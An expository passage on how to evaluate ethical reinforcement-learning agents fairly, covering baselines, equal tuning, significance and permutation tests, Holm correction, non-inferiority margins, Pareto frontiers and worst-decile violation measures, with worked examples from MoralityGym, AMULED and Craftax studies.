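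| Scenario | Highest concern | Random | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | PPO Shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushOrSwitchSelfSacrifice | no harm by a personal act | 0.955 | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 |
| PushSelfSacrifice | no harm by a personal act | 0.818 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.792 | 0.977 |
| SwitchStandard | fewest harmed | 0.297 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.935 |
| Switch7 | fewest harmed | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.786 |

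PPO Shaped had the highest score in all 14 comparisons. The random agent beat PPO in 12, PPO-Lagrangian in 13 and CPO in two.

The random agent's score of 0.955 implies that it broke the scenario's highest norm, which forbids harming someone by a personal act such as a push, only about 5% of the time. To push someone, the agent has to stand next to them and choose one particular action out of six, which rarely happens by chance, so the high score isn't evidence of moral insight. PPO's score of 0.192 implies that it broke the norm about 80% of the time. It loses 100 points if a trolley hits it, so it may have learned to protect itself by pushing others. In Switch7, where a good outcome requires the agent to operate several levers correctly, the random agent scored only 0.051.

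A moral score can therefore be high because an agent is incompetent. An agent that does nothing would benefit even more, since it scores 0.995 in the earlier trolley example when avoiding personal harm ranks first. The task return would show that both agents are incompetent, because neither reliably reaches its goal. MoralityGym's software calculates the return, but the published table contains only moral scores, so readers can't tell how much of the random agent's 0.955 came from episodes in which it completed the task.

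An evaluator should report each agent's return next to its moral score. If one agent does better on both, the comparison is easy. If not, the evaluator can compare violations among agents with similar returns, as Singh and colleagues do in Craftax.

PPO-Lagrangian learned from the moral cost, yet it scored no higher than task-only PPO in 10 of the 14 comparisons. Rosen and colleagues conclude that existing safe-learning methods often fail at moral dilemmas, but CPO did much better with the same cost signal, so the problem may lie in how PPO-Lagrangian was set up. Both constrained learners had a violation budget of zero. If every option in a dilemma harms someone and the cost counts all harm, no policy can stay within that budget. And with a budget of zero and a cost that is never negative, λ can never fall.

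### Equal tuning

A learning algorithm's *hyperparameters* are the settings that its designer fixes before training, such as the learning rate or the size of a moral penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a comparison biased if the researchers tune their own method's hyperparameters extensively but leave the baseline's at their defaults. It defines a strong baseline as one tuned with at least as much care and computing power as the new method, and recommends stating the tuning budget.

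Tuning can reverse a ranking. Suppose method A produces robots that wake 1.0 baby per episode under any settings. Method B wakes 0.2 under a fifth of its possible settings and 2.0 under the rest. If a researcher tries n random settings of method B and keeps the best, the expected number of wakings is

2.0 − 1.8 × (1 − 0.8^n).

That is 1.64 for one trial, 1.12 for three, 0.94 for four and 0.39 for ten. Method A wins if the researcher tries up to three settings, and method B wins if they try more.

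*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recounts that SimPLe's developers claimed their algorithm outperformed an older one, Rainbow, on an Atari benchmark. Other researchers then tuned Rainbow properly and found it significantly stronger. The paper argues that an algorithm's performance often depends more on its hyperparameters than on its mathematical properties.

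*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) suggests 25 to 50 hyperparameter-tuning trials as a practical compromise. On continuous-control tasks, where actions are quantities such as forces, most of the improvement in the best score came within that range, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to approach the one found with the full budget of 200 trials. On tasks with discrete actions, which are closer to Finding Milk, the ranking settled faster, mostly within 10 to 25 trials. Across the experiment, scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between random seeds.

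More tuning doesn't always change how algorithms rank. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026), one algorithm led overall on the continuous tasks at every tuning budget. Its rank on single tasks was less stable. With each method's best settings, it never ranked below fourth on any of 14 tasks, but with typical settings it fell to seventh on one of them. Most researchers who test ethical agents have only one or two tasks, so they can't rely on the stability of an average over many.

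*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) gave each method the same tuning budget of 30 trials. Each trial had 20 training runs of a million steps, though the researchers stopped unpromising trials early. On three control tasks, they then trained each method 100 more times at its best settings, using fresh seeds, because the winning trial's score may be partly due to luck.

Researchers evaluating ethical agents must also decide what to tune for. If they choose the new method's settings by its moral score and the baseline's by its return, the comparison is unfair even if both methods get the same number of trials. Both need to be tuned for the same target, such as the fewest wakings among robots that reach the milk within 15 steps.

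Using default settings for every method can also make a comparison unfair, because the defaults may suit one method better than another. Rosen and colleagues mostly used defaults. They took PPO and PPO Shaped from one software library and the two constrained learners from another, with different batch sizes and learning rates. PPO and PPO Shaped share the same code and settings, so the comparison between them is the fairest. The gap between PPO Shaped and CPO could be partly due to the difference in software.

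### Equal training, information and moral signal

Agents also need the same amount of training, measured in environment steps. If a method fine-tunes an existing policy, its total includes the steps used to train that policy, and the baselines should get the same total.

Equal information means the agents observe the same things. For example, Dubey and colleagues' robots sense the nearest babies, while Wu and Lin's original robot knew only its own position. Comparing scores between the two studies would therefore be misleading even if the rooms were identical.

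The moral signal is the information about right and wrong that an agent receives during training. A task-only agent receives none, so beating it shows that the signal has an effect, but not that the new method uses it well. To test that, the evaluator needs a baseline that learns from the same signal, as CPO and PPO Shaped do in MoralityGym. If the new method is meant to replace the signal, for instance with feedback from a language model, it should differ from the baseline only in the signal.

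### Was AMULED's comparison fair?

The tuning favoured AMULED over the hand-written reward. Dubey and colleagues tried four language models on the same two tasks and chose GPT-4o-mini because it performed best. With Mistral NeMo, the robot soothed only 2.2 crying babies, fewer than the task-only robot, and with the largest Llama model it took 20.0 steps to reach the milk. They also varied λ_KL and found that 2.5 gave the best trade-off. For the hand-written reward, they report only one set of weights per task. This difference hardly matters in Finding Milk, where the hand-written reward did better anyway, but it could account for much of AMULED's advantage in collisions in the driving task.

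AMULED also trained for longer than the task-only agent and the agent with the hand-written reward. All three trained for 500,000 steps, but AMULED was then fine-tuned. The article's table of settings doesn't show how long the fine-tuning lasted. The extra training probably doesn't explain AMULED's advantage over the task-only robot, which already took the shortest route and wasn't rewarded for avoiding babies, however long it trained. It could more plausibly explain AMULED's advantage in the driving task, where the agent with the hand-written reward may not have finished learning.

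The robots observed the same eight numbers in Finding Milk, so they had equal information after training. During training, the language model also received the number of crying babies left in the room, which isn't part of the robot's state.

The moral signals from the language model and the hand-written reward were more alike than they seem. In the Finding Milk prompt, printed in the earlier version of the study, Dubey and colleagues explain that entering a cell wakes a sleeping baby or pacifies a crying one, and they tell the model to consider both effects when choosing a move. AMULED's designers therefore still had to identify the morally relevant events. Using a language model only saved them from deciding how many points each event was worth.

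AMULED's fairest comparison is with simulated-human feedback, because both agents started from a base policy and had the same kind of fine-tuning, but that baseline was weak. A stronger baseline would be the base policy fine-tuned with the hand-written reward, using the same number of extra steps and the same penalty for departing from the original policy. Any remaining difference would come from the moral signal. In the driving task, the penalty for departing from the base policy might by itself prevent many of the 167 lane changes, since the base policy made only 16.

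A further control would fine-tune the robot with a meaningless moral score of 0.25 for every move. Even this score could change the robot's behaviour, because the fine-tuning reward no longer includes anything for reaching the milk, and a positive score at every step favours longer episodes. The control would show how much of the robot's behaviour comes from this effect and how much from the language model's moral judgements. It would also take little compute, because it needs no language model and the robot's neural networks have only two hidden layers of 64 units each.

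## When is one agent shown to be better than another?

Even with a fair baseline, one agent can outscore another by luck. To show that one agent is better, an evaluator has to estimate the difference between their scores and how uncertain that difference is. Such comparisons are common. Jordan and colleagues found that 91% of the reinforcement-learning papers with experiments at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, compared performance.

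### The interval for the difference

Suppose robot A wakes 3.0 babies per episode and robot B wakes 3.8, each with a 95% confidence interval of ± 0.5. The intervals, 2.5 to 3.5 and 3.3 to 4.3, overlap, so many readers would conclude that the robots might be equally good.

That conclusion is wrong. Each average has a standard error of 0.5/1.96 = 0.255. If the two tests are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.255² + 0.255²) = 0.36. The observed difference of 0.8 is therefore 0.8/0.36 = 2.2 standard errors from zero. The *p-value*, which is the probability of a difference at least this large in either direction if the robots were really equal, is about 0.03, below the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.8 ± 0.71, or 0.09 to 1.51, which excludes zero.

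Two intervals that each extend h on either side of the mean stop overlapping when the means are 2h apart, but the difference is already significant at 1.41h. Requiring the intervals not to overlap is therefore equivalent to requiring a p-value below about 0.006, and it doubles the number of episodes needed to detect the same difference. Jordan and colleagues use this stricter rule when they count how many algorithms might be the best, so they may somewhat overstate the number of runs needed to separate two algorithms.

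### Welch's test and the permutation test

With few observations, the evaluator has to replace z with a t statistic. Welch's version allows the two agents to have different spreads and different numbers of observations:

t = (x̄_A − x̄_B) / √( s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B ).

The multiplier for the interval depends on the *degrees of freedom*, which measure how much information the data contain about the spread. For one sample, they are n − 1. For Welch's test, they are

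(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)² / [ (s_A²/n_A)²/(n_A − 1) + (s_B²/n_B)²/(n_B − 1) ].

Suppose an evaluator trains ten robots with each of two methods and averages each robot's wakings over many episodes. Each trained robot counts as one observation, because the claim is about methods. Method A's robots average 0.6 wakings with a standard deviation of 0.3, and method B's average 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference is √(0.009 + 0.064) = 0.27, so t is 2.2 with 11.5 degrees of freedom. With a multiplier of 2.19, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.01 to 1.19. Method A is better by this test, but the interval barely excludes zero.

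Welch's test can miss an obvious difference if one robot is much worse than the rest. Suppose method A's four robots wake 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 babies per episode, and method B's wake 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 4.0. Each of method A's robots wakes fewer babies than any of method B's, yet Welch's p-value is about 0.2, because the robot that wakes 4.0 babies inflates method B's standard deviation.

A *permutation test* avoids this problem. If the methods were equivalent, the labels A and B would be arbitrary, and any division of the eight robots into two groups of four would have been equally likely. Only two of the 70 possible divisions give a difference as large as the observed one, the actual division and the same division with the labels swapped, so p is 2/70, or about 0.03.

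With three robots per method, there are only 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. The MoralityGym and Craftax studies trained three policies per method, so no permutation test over runs could find a difference between two methods on a single task that is significant at the 0.05 level. The smallest possible p-value is 0.03 with four runs per method and 0.008 with five.

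The permutation test assumes that equivalent methods produce the same distribution of results. If two methods have the same average but one's results vary more, the test can indicate a difference in averages too often, especially when the methods have different numbers of results.

### Testing both agents in the same rooms

Some rooms are harder than others for any robot. In a *paired evaluation*, both agents face the same layouts and random events, and the evaluator analyses the difference between their results in each episode. The table shows an invented test with five rooms.

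| Room | Woken by robot A | Woken by robot B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

The interval for the difference is −1.55 to 3.15 when these results are treated as two separate samples. The t interval for the five paired differences is 0.24 to 1.36. The average difference is the same, but pairing removes the variation between rooms.

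The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the agents' results. Over n rooms,

variance of the average difference = (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)/n,

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of single episodes. If both equal σ, this simplifies to 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. A correlation of 0.6 reduces the variance from 2σ²/n to 0.8σ²/n, so the evaluator needs 2.5 times fewer episodes for the same precision. With σ = 1 and a target standard error of 0.05, that means 320 episodes per agent instead of 800. If the correlation were negative, pairing would make the estimate less precise, but this is unlikely when the same rooms are difficult for both agents.

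When two agents are tested in the same rooms and each episode is scored only as clean or violating, the rooms where they get the same result don't help show which is better. Suppose that in 200 rooms, only robot A violates the rule in two and only robot B does in ten. If the robots were equally prone to violations, each would have a 50% chance of being the violator in any of those 12 rooms. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 2 to 10, in either direction, would then be 0.04. This calculation is the exact version of McNemar's test.

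Giving both agents the same seed doesn't guarantee that they face the same events. In the driving task, a policy that draws a random number to choose its action changes which number the simulator draws next, so the traffic may soon differ between the agents. The evaluator can prevent this by using separate random-number generators for the traffic and the agent, or by fixing the traffic in advance.

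Pairing episodes also doesn't replace repeated training. If an evaluator trains one robot with each method and tests both in the same 10,000 rooms, the result is a precise comparison of those two robots, but it doesn't show how much the methods' results vary between training runs. With R independent training runs per method and a between-run standard deviation of σ_b for both, the variance of the estimated difference between the methods can't fall below 2σ_b²/R, however many rooms the robots share. If σ_b is 0.5, the standard error is at least 0.71 with one run per method and 0.13 with 30.

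Evaluators can sometimes pair part of the training as well. For example, an evaluator could fine-tune each of 50 base policies twice, once with AMULED and once with simulated-human feedback. Subtracting one result from the other for each base policy would remove much of the random variation from the first stage of training.

### Fifteen rivals and three goals

Evaluators of ethical agents usually test several goals and several rival agents, which makes it more likely that some result will be significant by chance. *Chapter 26 Ethics In Statistics* gives the example of a study that reported cardiovascular benefits from blueberries. Researchers had tested dozens of substances at the 5% level, so a few were likely to look beneficial by accident.

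In Finding Milk, Dubey and colleagues compare AMULED with 15 rivals on three measures, which makes 45 tests. If AMULED were equal to all its rivals on every measure, testing at the 5% level would produce 45 × 0.05 = 2.25 false positives on average. The tests all use the same AMULED results, so they aren't independent, but that doesn't change the average. If they were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95^45, or about 90%.

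The simplest remedy is *Bonferroni's correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 45 p-values would have to be below 0.0011. *Holm's correction* gives the same protection against false positives and detects at least as many real differences. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with

0.05/(m − k + 1),

stopping at the first one that is too large. Suppose three tests give p-values of 0.012, 0.020 and 0.060. Bonferroni compares all three with 0.0167, so only the first passes. Holm compares the second with 0.025, so it passes too, while the third fails against 0.05. With either method, the chance of making even one false positive is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

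Dubey and colleagues report 18 of the 45 p-values as below 0.01 and 20 as exactly 1.000. They don't name the test or any correction for multiple comparisons in the article's text. If the p-values are uncorrected, readers can't tell from "below 0.01" whether a result meets Holm's strictest threshold of 0.0011.

The p-values in the table are almost certainly corrected for multiple comparisons. An uncorrected p-value reaches 1.000 only when the two results are practically identical, but the table has 1.000 for agents whose averages clearly differ. For example, the version of AMULED that takes a majority vote among the five ethical approaches soothed an average of 4.7 crying babies, against 4.9 for AMULED. Bonferroni's and Holm's methods can both be applied by multiplying the p-values instead of lowering the threshold, and any product above 1 is reported as 1.000, which would explain why that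 value is so common. The test also seems to have used each agent's own spread, as Welch's test does, because two agents with the same average number of soothed babies have different p-values (0.445 and 0.712).

If the correction covered all 45 tests, the 18 significant results are unlikely to include any false positives. These 18 include AMULED's gains on both sub-goals over both the task-only robot and the one trained on simulated-human feedback. They also include one result against AMULED, which is that the robot with the hand-written reward woke significantly fewer babies.

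The p-values give less support to AMULED's way of combining the five approaches. Dubey and colleagues write that it gives the best overall outcome across all metrics in Finding Milk, compared with simpler methods. But only two of the nine relevant differences are significant, both between AMULED and the plain average. The majority vote doesn't differ significantly from AMULED on any measure in Finding Milk. In the driving task, it made significantly fewer lane changes than AMULED and didn't differ significantly on collisions or rescues. Voting may still be worse, since 50 episodes may be too few to detect a modest difference, but these results don't show that AMULED's more complicated formula is better.

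Similarly, Dubey and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini over other language models and report significant differences on every goal except the number of people rescued. But against the largest Llama model, the differences in babies soothed, babies woken and collisions all have a p-value of 1.000. The Llama version was significantly slower to reach the milk but changed lanes significantly less often.

Correcting for 45 tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0011, which roughly doubles the number of episodes needed to detect a given difference with 80% probability. An evaluator can avoid most of this increase by naming the main comparison in advance, such as AMULED against the task-only robot on three goals. Correcting for those three tests takes only about a third more episodes than no correction. The other 42 comparisons can still be reported as exploratory.

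### "Without losing performance"

Researchers often claim that an agent became more ethical without getting worse at its task. Dubey and colleagues write that AMULED improves ethical behaviour "without substantially degrading task performance". In Finding Milk, the p-value for the difference in steps between AMULED and the task-only robot is 1.000, but a high p-value does not by itself show that they are equally fast.

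A corrected p-value of 1.000 doesn't show that two agents perform equally, partly because the correction can turn a small p-value into 1.000. Judging by the published percentages, AMULED took 709 steps over 50 episodes and the task-only robot took 700, the minimum possible. If the nine extra steps came from four detours of two steps each and one bump into a wall, the average difference would be 0.18 steps per episode, with a standard error of 0.08 and an uncorrected p-value of 0.028. Bonferroni's correction for 45 tests would multiply this p-value by 45 and cap the result at 1, giving 1.000.

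A high p-value can also result from too little data. The fewer episodes an evaluator runs, the harder it is to find a significant loss. If "no significant difference" is treated as "no loss", an evaluator can more easily conclude that an agent has no loss by running fewer episodes.

To support the claim, the evaluator needs a *non-inferiority test*. This requires a *non-inferiority margin*, δ, the largest loss on the primary goal that would still count as acceptable, fixed before the test. For the number of steps, the new agent is non-inferior if

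μ_new − μ_baseline < δ,

where each μ is an agent's true average. The evaluator can claim this if the upper end of the 95% interval for the difference is below δ.

Take a margin of one step on the 14-step path, or about 7%. The table shows how the two kinds of test can disagree.

| 95% interval for the extra steps | Significantly slower? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 to 0.6 | no | yes |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | yes | yes |
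| −0.5 to 1.9 | no | not shown |
| 1.2 to 2.0 | yes | no |

In the second row, the robot is clearly slower, but by an amount the evaluator had agreed to accept. In the third row, the robot might be almost two steps slower, and reporting only "no significant difference" would hide this.

A narrower margin requires more episodes. If single episodes have a standard deviation of two steps and the two robots are really equally fast, the evaluator needs about 63 episodes per robot for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority with a margin of one step, and about 250 per robot with a margin of half a step.

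The full claim for an ethical agent in Finding Milk is that it soothes more crying babies, wakes fewer sleeping ones and takes less than one extra step on average. Since all three parts have to pass, the evaluator can test each at 5% without a correction. If the full claim is false, at least one part is false, and the test of that part will wrongly pass at most 5% of the time. However, requiring all three to pass makes a true improvement harder to detect. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and the tests are independent, the chance that all three succeed is 0.8³, or 51%. An evaluator who would accept an improvement on either sub-goal is making a weaker claim and needs to correct for having two chances to succeed.

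AMULED seems to pass this joint test against the task-only robot. Both sub-goals improved significantly. The article doesn't give the standard deviation of the steps, but it would be largest if all nine extra steps occurred in one episode. In that case, the standard error would be 0.18 and the 95% interval would end at 0.54 steps, well inside the margin. The t formula is unreliable when a single episode accounts for the whole difference, and choosing the margin after the results are known weakens the evidence. Still, the published numbers support the claim much better than the p-value of 1.000 does.

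The claim fails in Driving and Rescuing, where AMULED had one more collision per episode than the task-only agent, with a p-value below 0.01. The evaluator would need a margin of more than one collision to call AMULED non-inferior. This result is better described as a trade-off between collisions and rescues.

### When agents trade one goal for another

Agent A *Pareto-dominates* agent B if A is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of agents that no other agent dominates. Anyone who cares only about the listed goals can ignore agents outside the frontier.

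Consider only collisions and rescues in the driving task. Of the 16 agents in Dubey and colleagues' table, four are on the frontier:

| Agent on the frontier | Collisions | People rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Task-only | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| AMULED | 2.0 | 13.6 |
| AMULED with virtue ethics only | 4.1 | 14.7 |
| Hand-written moral reward | 12.5 | 19.1 |

AMULED dominates the agent trained on simulated-human feedback, but not the task-only agent.

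When lane changes count as a third goal, the frontier grows from four agents to nine. One of the new members is the consequentialist version, which crashed 8.7 times per episode but changed lanes least. An agent is less likely to be dominated when there are more goals, so being on the frontier is weaker evidence in its favor.

Sampling error also affects which agents are on the frontier. The version of AMULED that uses a plain average of the five approaches is on the three-goal frontier only because, judging by the percentages, it had one fewer collision in 50 episodes than the version that uses the largest Llama model. The Llama version did better on the other two goals. To allow for this, an evaluator can resample the training runs, recalculate the frontier each time and report how often each agent is on it.

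*Hypervolume* reduces a whole frontier to one number. The evaluator picks a reference point that is worse than any acceptable result, such as 15 collisions and no rescues. With two goals, the hypervolume is the area between the reference point and the frontier. To calculate it, the evaluator sorts the frontier agents by collisions, c, and adds up one strip for each agent:

hypervolume = Σ (c_{i+1} − c_i) × r_i,

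where r_i is the number of people agent i rescues, and the last strip ends at the reference point. For the four agents above, this is

(1.0 × 5.9) + (2.1 × 13.6) + (8.4 × 14.7) + (2.5 × 19.1) = 206.

Hypervolume is useful for comparing methods that can produce many agents. AMULED, for example, produces an agent with a different balance between task and moral goals for each strength of its penalty for departing from the base policy. A larger hypervolume means the method offers better combinations of the two goals overall. The researchers who ran the Craftax experiments also plot frontiers of return against violations.

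But agents with different combinations of collisions and rescues can have the same hypervolume. With the same reference point, an agent with 3 collisions and 10 rescues has a hypervolume of 12 × 10 = 120. An agent with 7 collisions and 15 rescues also has a hypervolume of 8 × 15 = 120, though a passenger would not think the two agents equally good.

The result also depends on the reference point. If it sets the limit at 15 collisions, removing AMULED from the frontier would lower the hypervolume by 16, and removing the agent with the hand-written reward, which crashes 12.5 times per episode, would lower it by 11. If the limit is 30 collisions, AMULED's contribution is still 16, but the other agent's rises to 77, so that agent appears more valuable. An evaluator who reports a hypervolume should also publish the frontier and the reference point.

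### Who sets the margin and the weights?

Choosing a non-inferiority margin is a moral decision as well as a technical one, because the margin sets how much task performance people should give up for the sake of others. An extra step on the way to the milk barely inconveniences the user, but an extra collision per episode could injure someone.

The people affected by an agent's decisions have a better claim to set the margin than the developer, who knows what the agent can achieve but benefits from a generous margin. Those people may disagree. In Finding Milk, the person waiting for the milk might accept a one-step delay, while the parents of the sleeping babies might accept ten. Dubey and colleagues propose two follow-up studies, in which ordinary participants would rate AMULED's decisions and ethicists or other specialists would assess a sample of them. Researchers could also ask these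 groups to set the margins before the next test.

Researchers often make these choices without presenting them as moral ones. Dubey and colleagues call lane changes the least consequential of the three driving measures, which makes AMULED's 54 lane changes per episode matter less. They may be right, but other drivers might disagree. They also say they weight the five ethical approaches equally, but the weights are equal only at the start because AMULED's formula then gives outliers less weight. They add that other users could choose different weights to reflect their own culture.

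Jordan and colleagues point out that an algorithm may rank first only because the weights favour it. One remedy they test treats the choice of weights as a two-player game, in which one player picks algorithms to maximise the combined score and the other picks weights to minimise it. The evaluator then uses the equilibrium weights. This prevents researchers from choosing weights that favour their own algorithm, but it makes the scores more uncertain. The method works for a set of benchmark games when no one has a strong view on which matters more. It is less suitable for moral goals, because the seriousness of a collision doesn't depend on which agents are being compared.

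An evaluator can report the range of weights for which each agent scores best, instead of choosing a single weight. Suppose an agent's score is its number of rescues minus w times its number of collisions. AMULED has the highest score of all 16 agents if w is between about 0.5 and 7.7. Above 7.7, the task-only agent, which has no moral training, scores best. For most values below 0.5, the agent with the hand-written reward does. Someone who thinks a collision is as bad as failing to rescue three people would therefore choose AMULED, while someone who thinks it is as bad as failing to rescue ten would choose the task-only agent.

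## Can an agent be ethical on average and still fail?

Suppose two robots in Finding Milk each wake 100 babies in 100 episodes. The first wakes exactly one baby every time. The second wakes nobody in 80 episodes and five babies in each of the other 20. Both average one waking per episode, but a nurse who can settle one crying baby may not manage five at once.

Singh and colleagues argue that averages are the wrong target for ethical agents, because good conduct in one episode doesn't undo harm in another. In Craftax, for example, sparing cows in one episode doesn't bring back a cow killed in an earlier one. A limit on the average still lets clean episodes make up for bad ones. The second robot meets a limit of one waking per episode on average, because it wakes five babies in each of 20 episodes and none in the other 80.

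This is a good reason to look at episodes separately, but it doesn't prove that concentrated harm is worse than the same harm spread out. Both robots wake 100 babies, so anyone who prefers the first robot needs a further reason, such as that harm grows faster than the number of babies woken (five crying babies overwhelm the nurse) or that it is unfair for a few wards to bear all of it. If no such reason applies, only the total matters, and the average measures it.

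### Two measures besides the mean

The share of episodes with at least one violation shows how often an agent does any harm. The *worst-decile mean* shows how bad its bad episodes are. To calculate it, the evaluator sorts the N episodes by their number of violations, V, and averages the worst tenth:

worst-decile mean = (1/m) × (sum of the m largest values of V), where m is N/10, rounded up.

Statisticians call this quantity the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at 10%. The first robot has a violation in every episode and a worst-decile mean of 1. The second has a violation in only 20% of episodes, but a worst-decile mean of 5. The two measures rank the robots in opposite orders, so an evaluator should report both.

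Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested safe-learning algorithms on simulated robot tasks with a budget of 25 cost points per episode. On one navigation task, CPO met the budget with an average of 19 points, but it averaged 139 in the worst tenth of its episodes. On another task, an algorithm they developed averaged 20 points overall and 204 in the worst tenth. When costs can't be negative, the average over the worst tenth can be at most ten times the overall average, so practically all of that algorithm's violations occurred in those episodes.

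### Judging before or after averaging

Let G be an episode's return and number of violations, and let u be a *utility function* that turns them into a single score. An evaluator can average G over episodes and then score the average, u(E[G]), or score each episode and then average the scores, E[u(G)]. Researchers call the first scalarised expected returns and the second expected scalarised returns.

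Suppose an episode's score equals its return if the robot wakes at most one baby, and is zero otherwise. Two robots each play two episodes, and every episode has a return of 7.

| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | u(E[G]) | E[u(G)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 1 woken, worth 7 | 1 woken, worth 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Robot B | 0 woken, worth 7 | 2 woken, worth 0 | 7 | 3.5 |

Both robots average a return of 7 and one woken baby per episode, so they tie if the evaluator averages the episodes before scoring them. The evaluator has to score each episode separately to see that robot B broke the limit.

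The order makes no difference if the utility is a weighted sum, such as the return minus w points per waking. Both robots score 7 − w in either order, so no value of w ranks robot A higher. A weighted sum therefore can't express a limit that applies within each episode.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) recommends averaging first when the same user runs the policy many times and the results accumulate. It recommends scoring first when each episode affects a different person. For example, a patient who receives a treatment once cares about that outcome, not the average over all patients.

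An episode may also be the wrong period over which to measure harm. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, simulated a schedule for three workers who handle toxic substances, where both a large daily dose and a large monthly total are harmful. A policy trained on monthly totals kept all three workers near the monthly threshold, but sometimes exceeded the daily one. A policy trained on long-run averages protected two workers by giving the least experienced one the most toxic work. A policy trained on all the timescales at once sacrificed that worker even more often, which Mertens and colleagues take as a sign that the company needs more staff or better protection. This is one invented problem, but it shows that limiting harm per episode doesn't limit it over shorter or longer periods.

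### Four ways to train an agent in Craftax

Singh and colleagues tested whether the order of averaging and scoring matters in practice. Their study, still under review, compares four training methods on the three Craftax dilemmas: No Killing, Sustainability and Proportional Force.

- The fixed-penalty agents lose 10 points for each step with a violation. In some versions, violations also end the episode.
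- The weighted-sum agents multiply that penalty by a weight between 0.1 and 10. At the lowest weight, a kill costs one point.
- The Lagrangian agents adjust the penalty during training to keep the average at or below 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 violations per episode.
- The per-episode agents maximise the average of a utility that Singh and colleagues calculate separately for each episode.

For an episode with return R and v violations, the per-episode utility is

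u = R / (1 + e^(−12(k + 0.5 − v))) − c × v,

where k is the number of violations the agent may commit in one episode and c is a small charge for each. With k = 1, c = 1 and a return of 34, an episode is worth 34 without a kill, 32.9 with one kill and −1.9 with two. The second kill therefore costs the agent almost everything it earned. The first is profitable, because a kill adds about 2.5 points to the return in No Killing and costs only one. The researchers set the charge low on purpose, so that the agent would use its allowance.

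The agent needs a reward at every step, so it receives the change in u since the previous step. Without discounting, these changes add up to the utility of the whole episode. The agent also observes its running totals of return and violations because it needs them to determine whether it has used up its allowance.

The study consists of 183 training runs of a billion steps each, with three seeds per setting. Thirty runs used fixed penalties or no moral signal, 45 used weighted sums, 36 used the Lagrangian method and 54 used per-episode utilities. The other 18 controlled for the extra observation. Each setting was tested on about 2,400 episodes.

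### Equal averages, different tails

On No Killing, the task-only agent had a mean return of 37.1. Every method lost five to six points of mean return when it reduced kills to almost zero. Between these extremes, all four methods lay on roughly the same frontier of mean return against mean violations, and adding the per-episode agents raised the hypervolume by only 6%.

Singh and colleagues expected this. Both averages depend only on how often a policy takes each action in each state, so a weighted sum with suitable weights can reach the best combinations of the two. If a new method had clearly beaten the weighted sums on this frontier, the most likely explanation would have been badly tuned weights.

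The methods might still distribute the same number of violations differently. To find out, Singh and colleagues compared agents at *matched return*, pairing a per-episode agent with the agent closest to it in mean return from each of the other methods. Without matching, an agent could look safer only because it had done less of the task.

| Agent on No Killing | Mean return | Episodes with a kill | Episodes with more than one kill | Worst-decile mean |
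|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode (at most one kill) | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian (average of 0.5) | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum (weight 0.1) | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The weighted-sum agent's return is close to the Lagrangian agent's, but 1.1 points higher. Singh and colleagues describe this difference as generous to the weighted sum. For the tail, it more likely puts the weighted sum at a disadvantage, because a higher return on this frontier comes with more kills. Another weighted-sum agent had a return of 32.9 and a worst-decile mean of 1.18. Linear interpolation between the two weighted-sum agents gives a worst-decile mean of about 1.7 at the Lagrangian agent's return of 34.2. This is less than the published 2.20 but still well above the Lagrangian agent's 1.04.

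The per-episode agent might also have done better only because it could see its running totals. The *observation control* tests this by giving the same totals to a weighted-sum agent. This agent had a worst-decile mean of 1.12 at a return of 32.5, close to the ordinary weighted-sum agent's 1.18 at a return of 32.9, so the totals alone made little difference. That makes sense, because a weighted sum gives each kill the same penalty however many came before.

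The control isn't matched on return to the per-episode agent, whose return was 34.2. Tails tend to lengthen as return rises, so the mismatch probably favours the control, but the control's tail was still longer. The training objective therefore seems responsible for the difference.

### Checking the numbers

The worst-decile means can be rebuilt from the shares of episodes with more than one kill. For the per-episode agent, the worst tenth of episodes consists of the 0.4% with two kills and another 9.6% with one:

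(0.4 × 2 + 9.6 × 1)/10 = 1.04.

For the Lagrangian agent, the same calculation gives (1.3 × 2 + 8.7 × 1)/10 = 1.13, and a few episodes with three kills account for the remaining 0.01. The weighted-sum agent had two kills in 12.1% of episodes and three or more in 1.7%, so every episode in its worst tenth had at least two. Its average is therefore at least (1.7 × 3 + 8.3 × 2)/10 = 2.17, and episodes with four or more kills account for the rest.

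Singh and colleagues report the two lowest means as 1.04 ± 0.07 and 1.14 ± 0.03, with a Welch t statistic of about 5.5. If the ± values were standard errors, t would be only 1.3. If they are 95% intervals over three seeds, dividing them by the multiplier of 4.30 gives standard errors of 0.016 and 0.007, and

t = 0.10/√(0.016² + 0.007²) ≈ 5.7,

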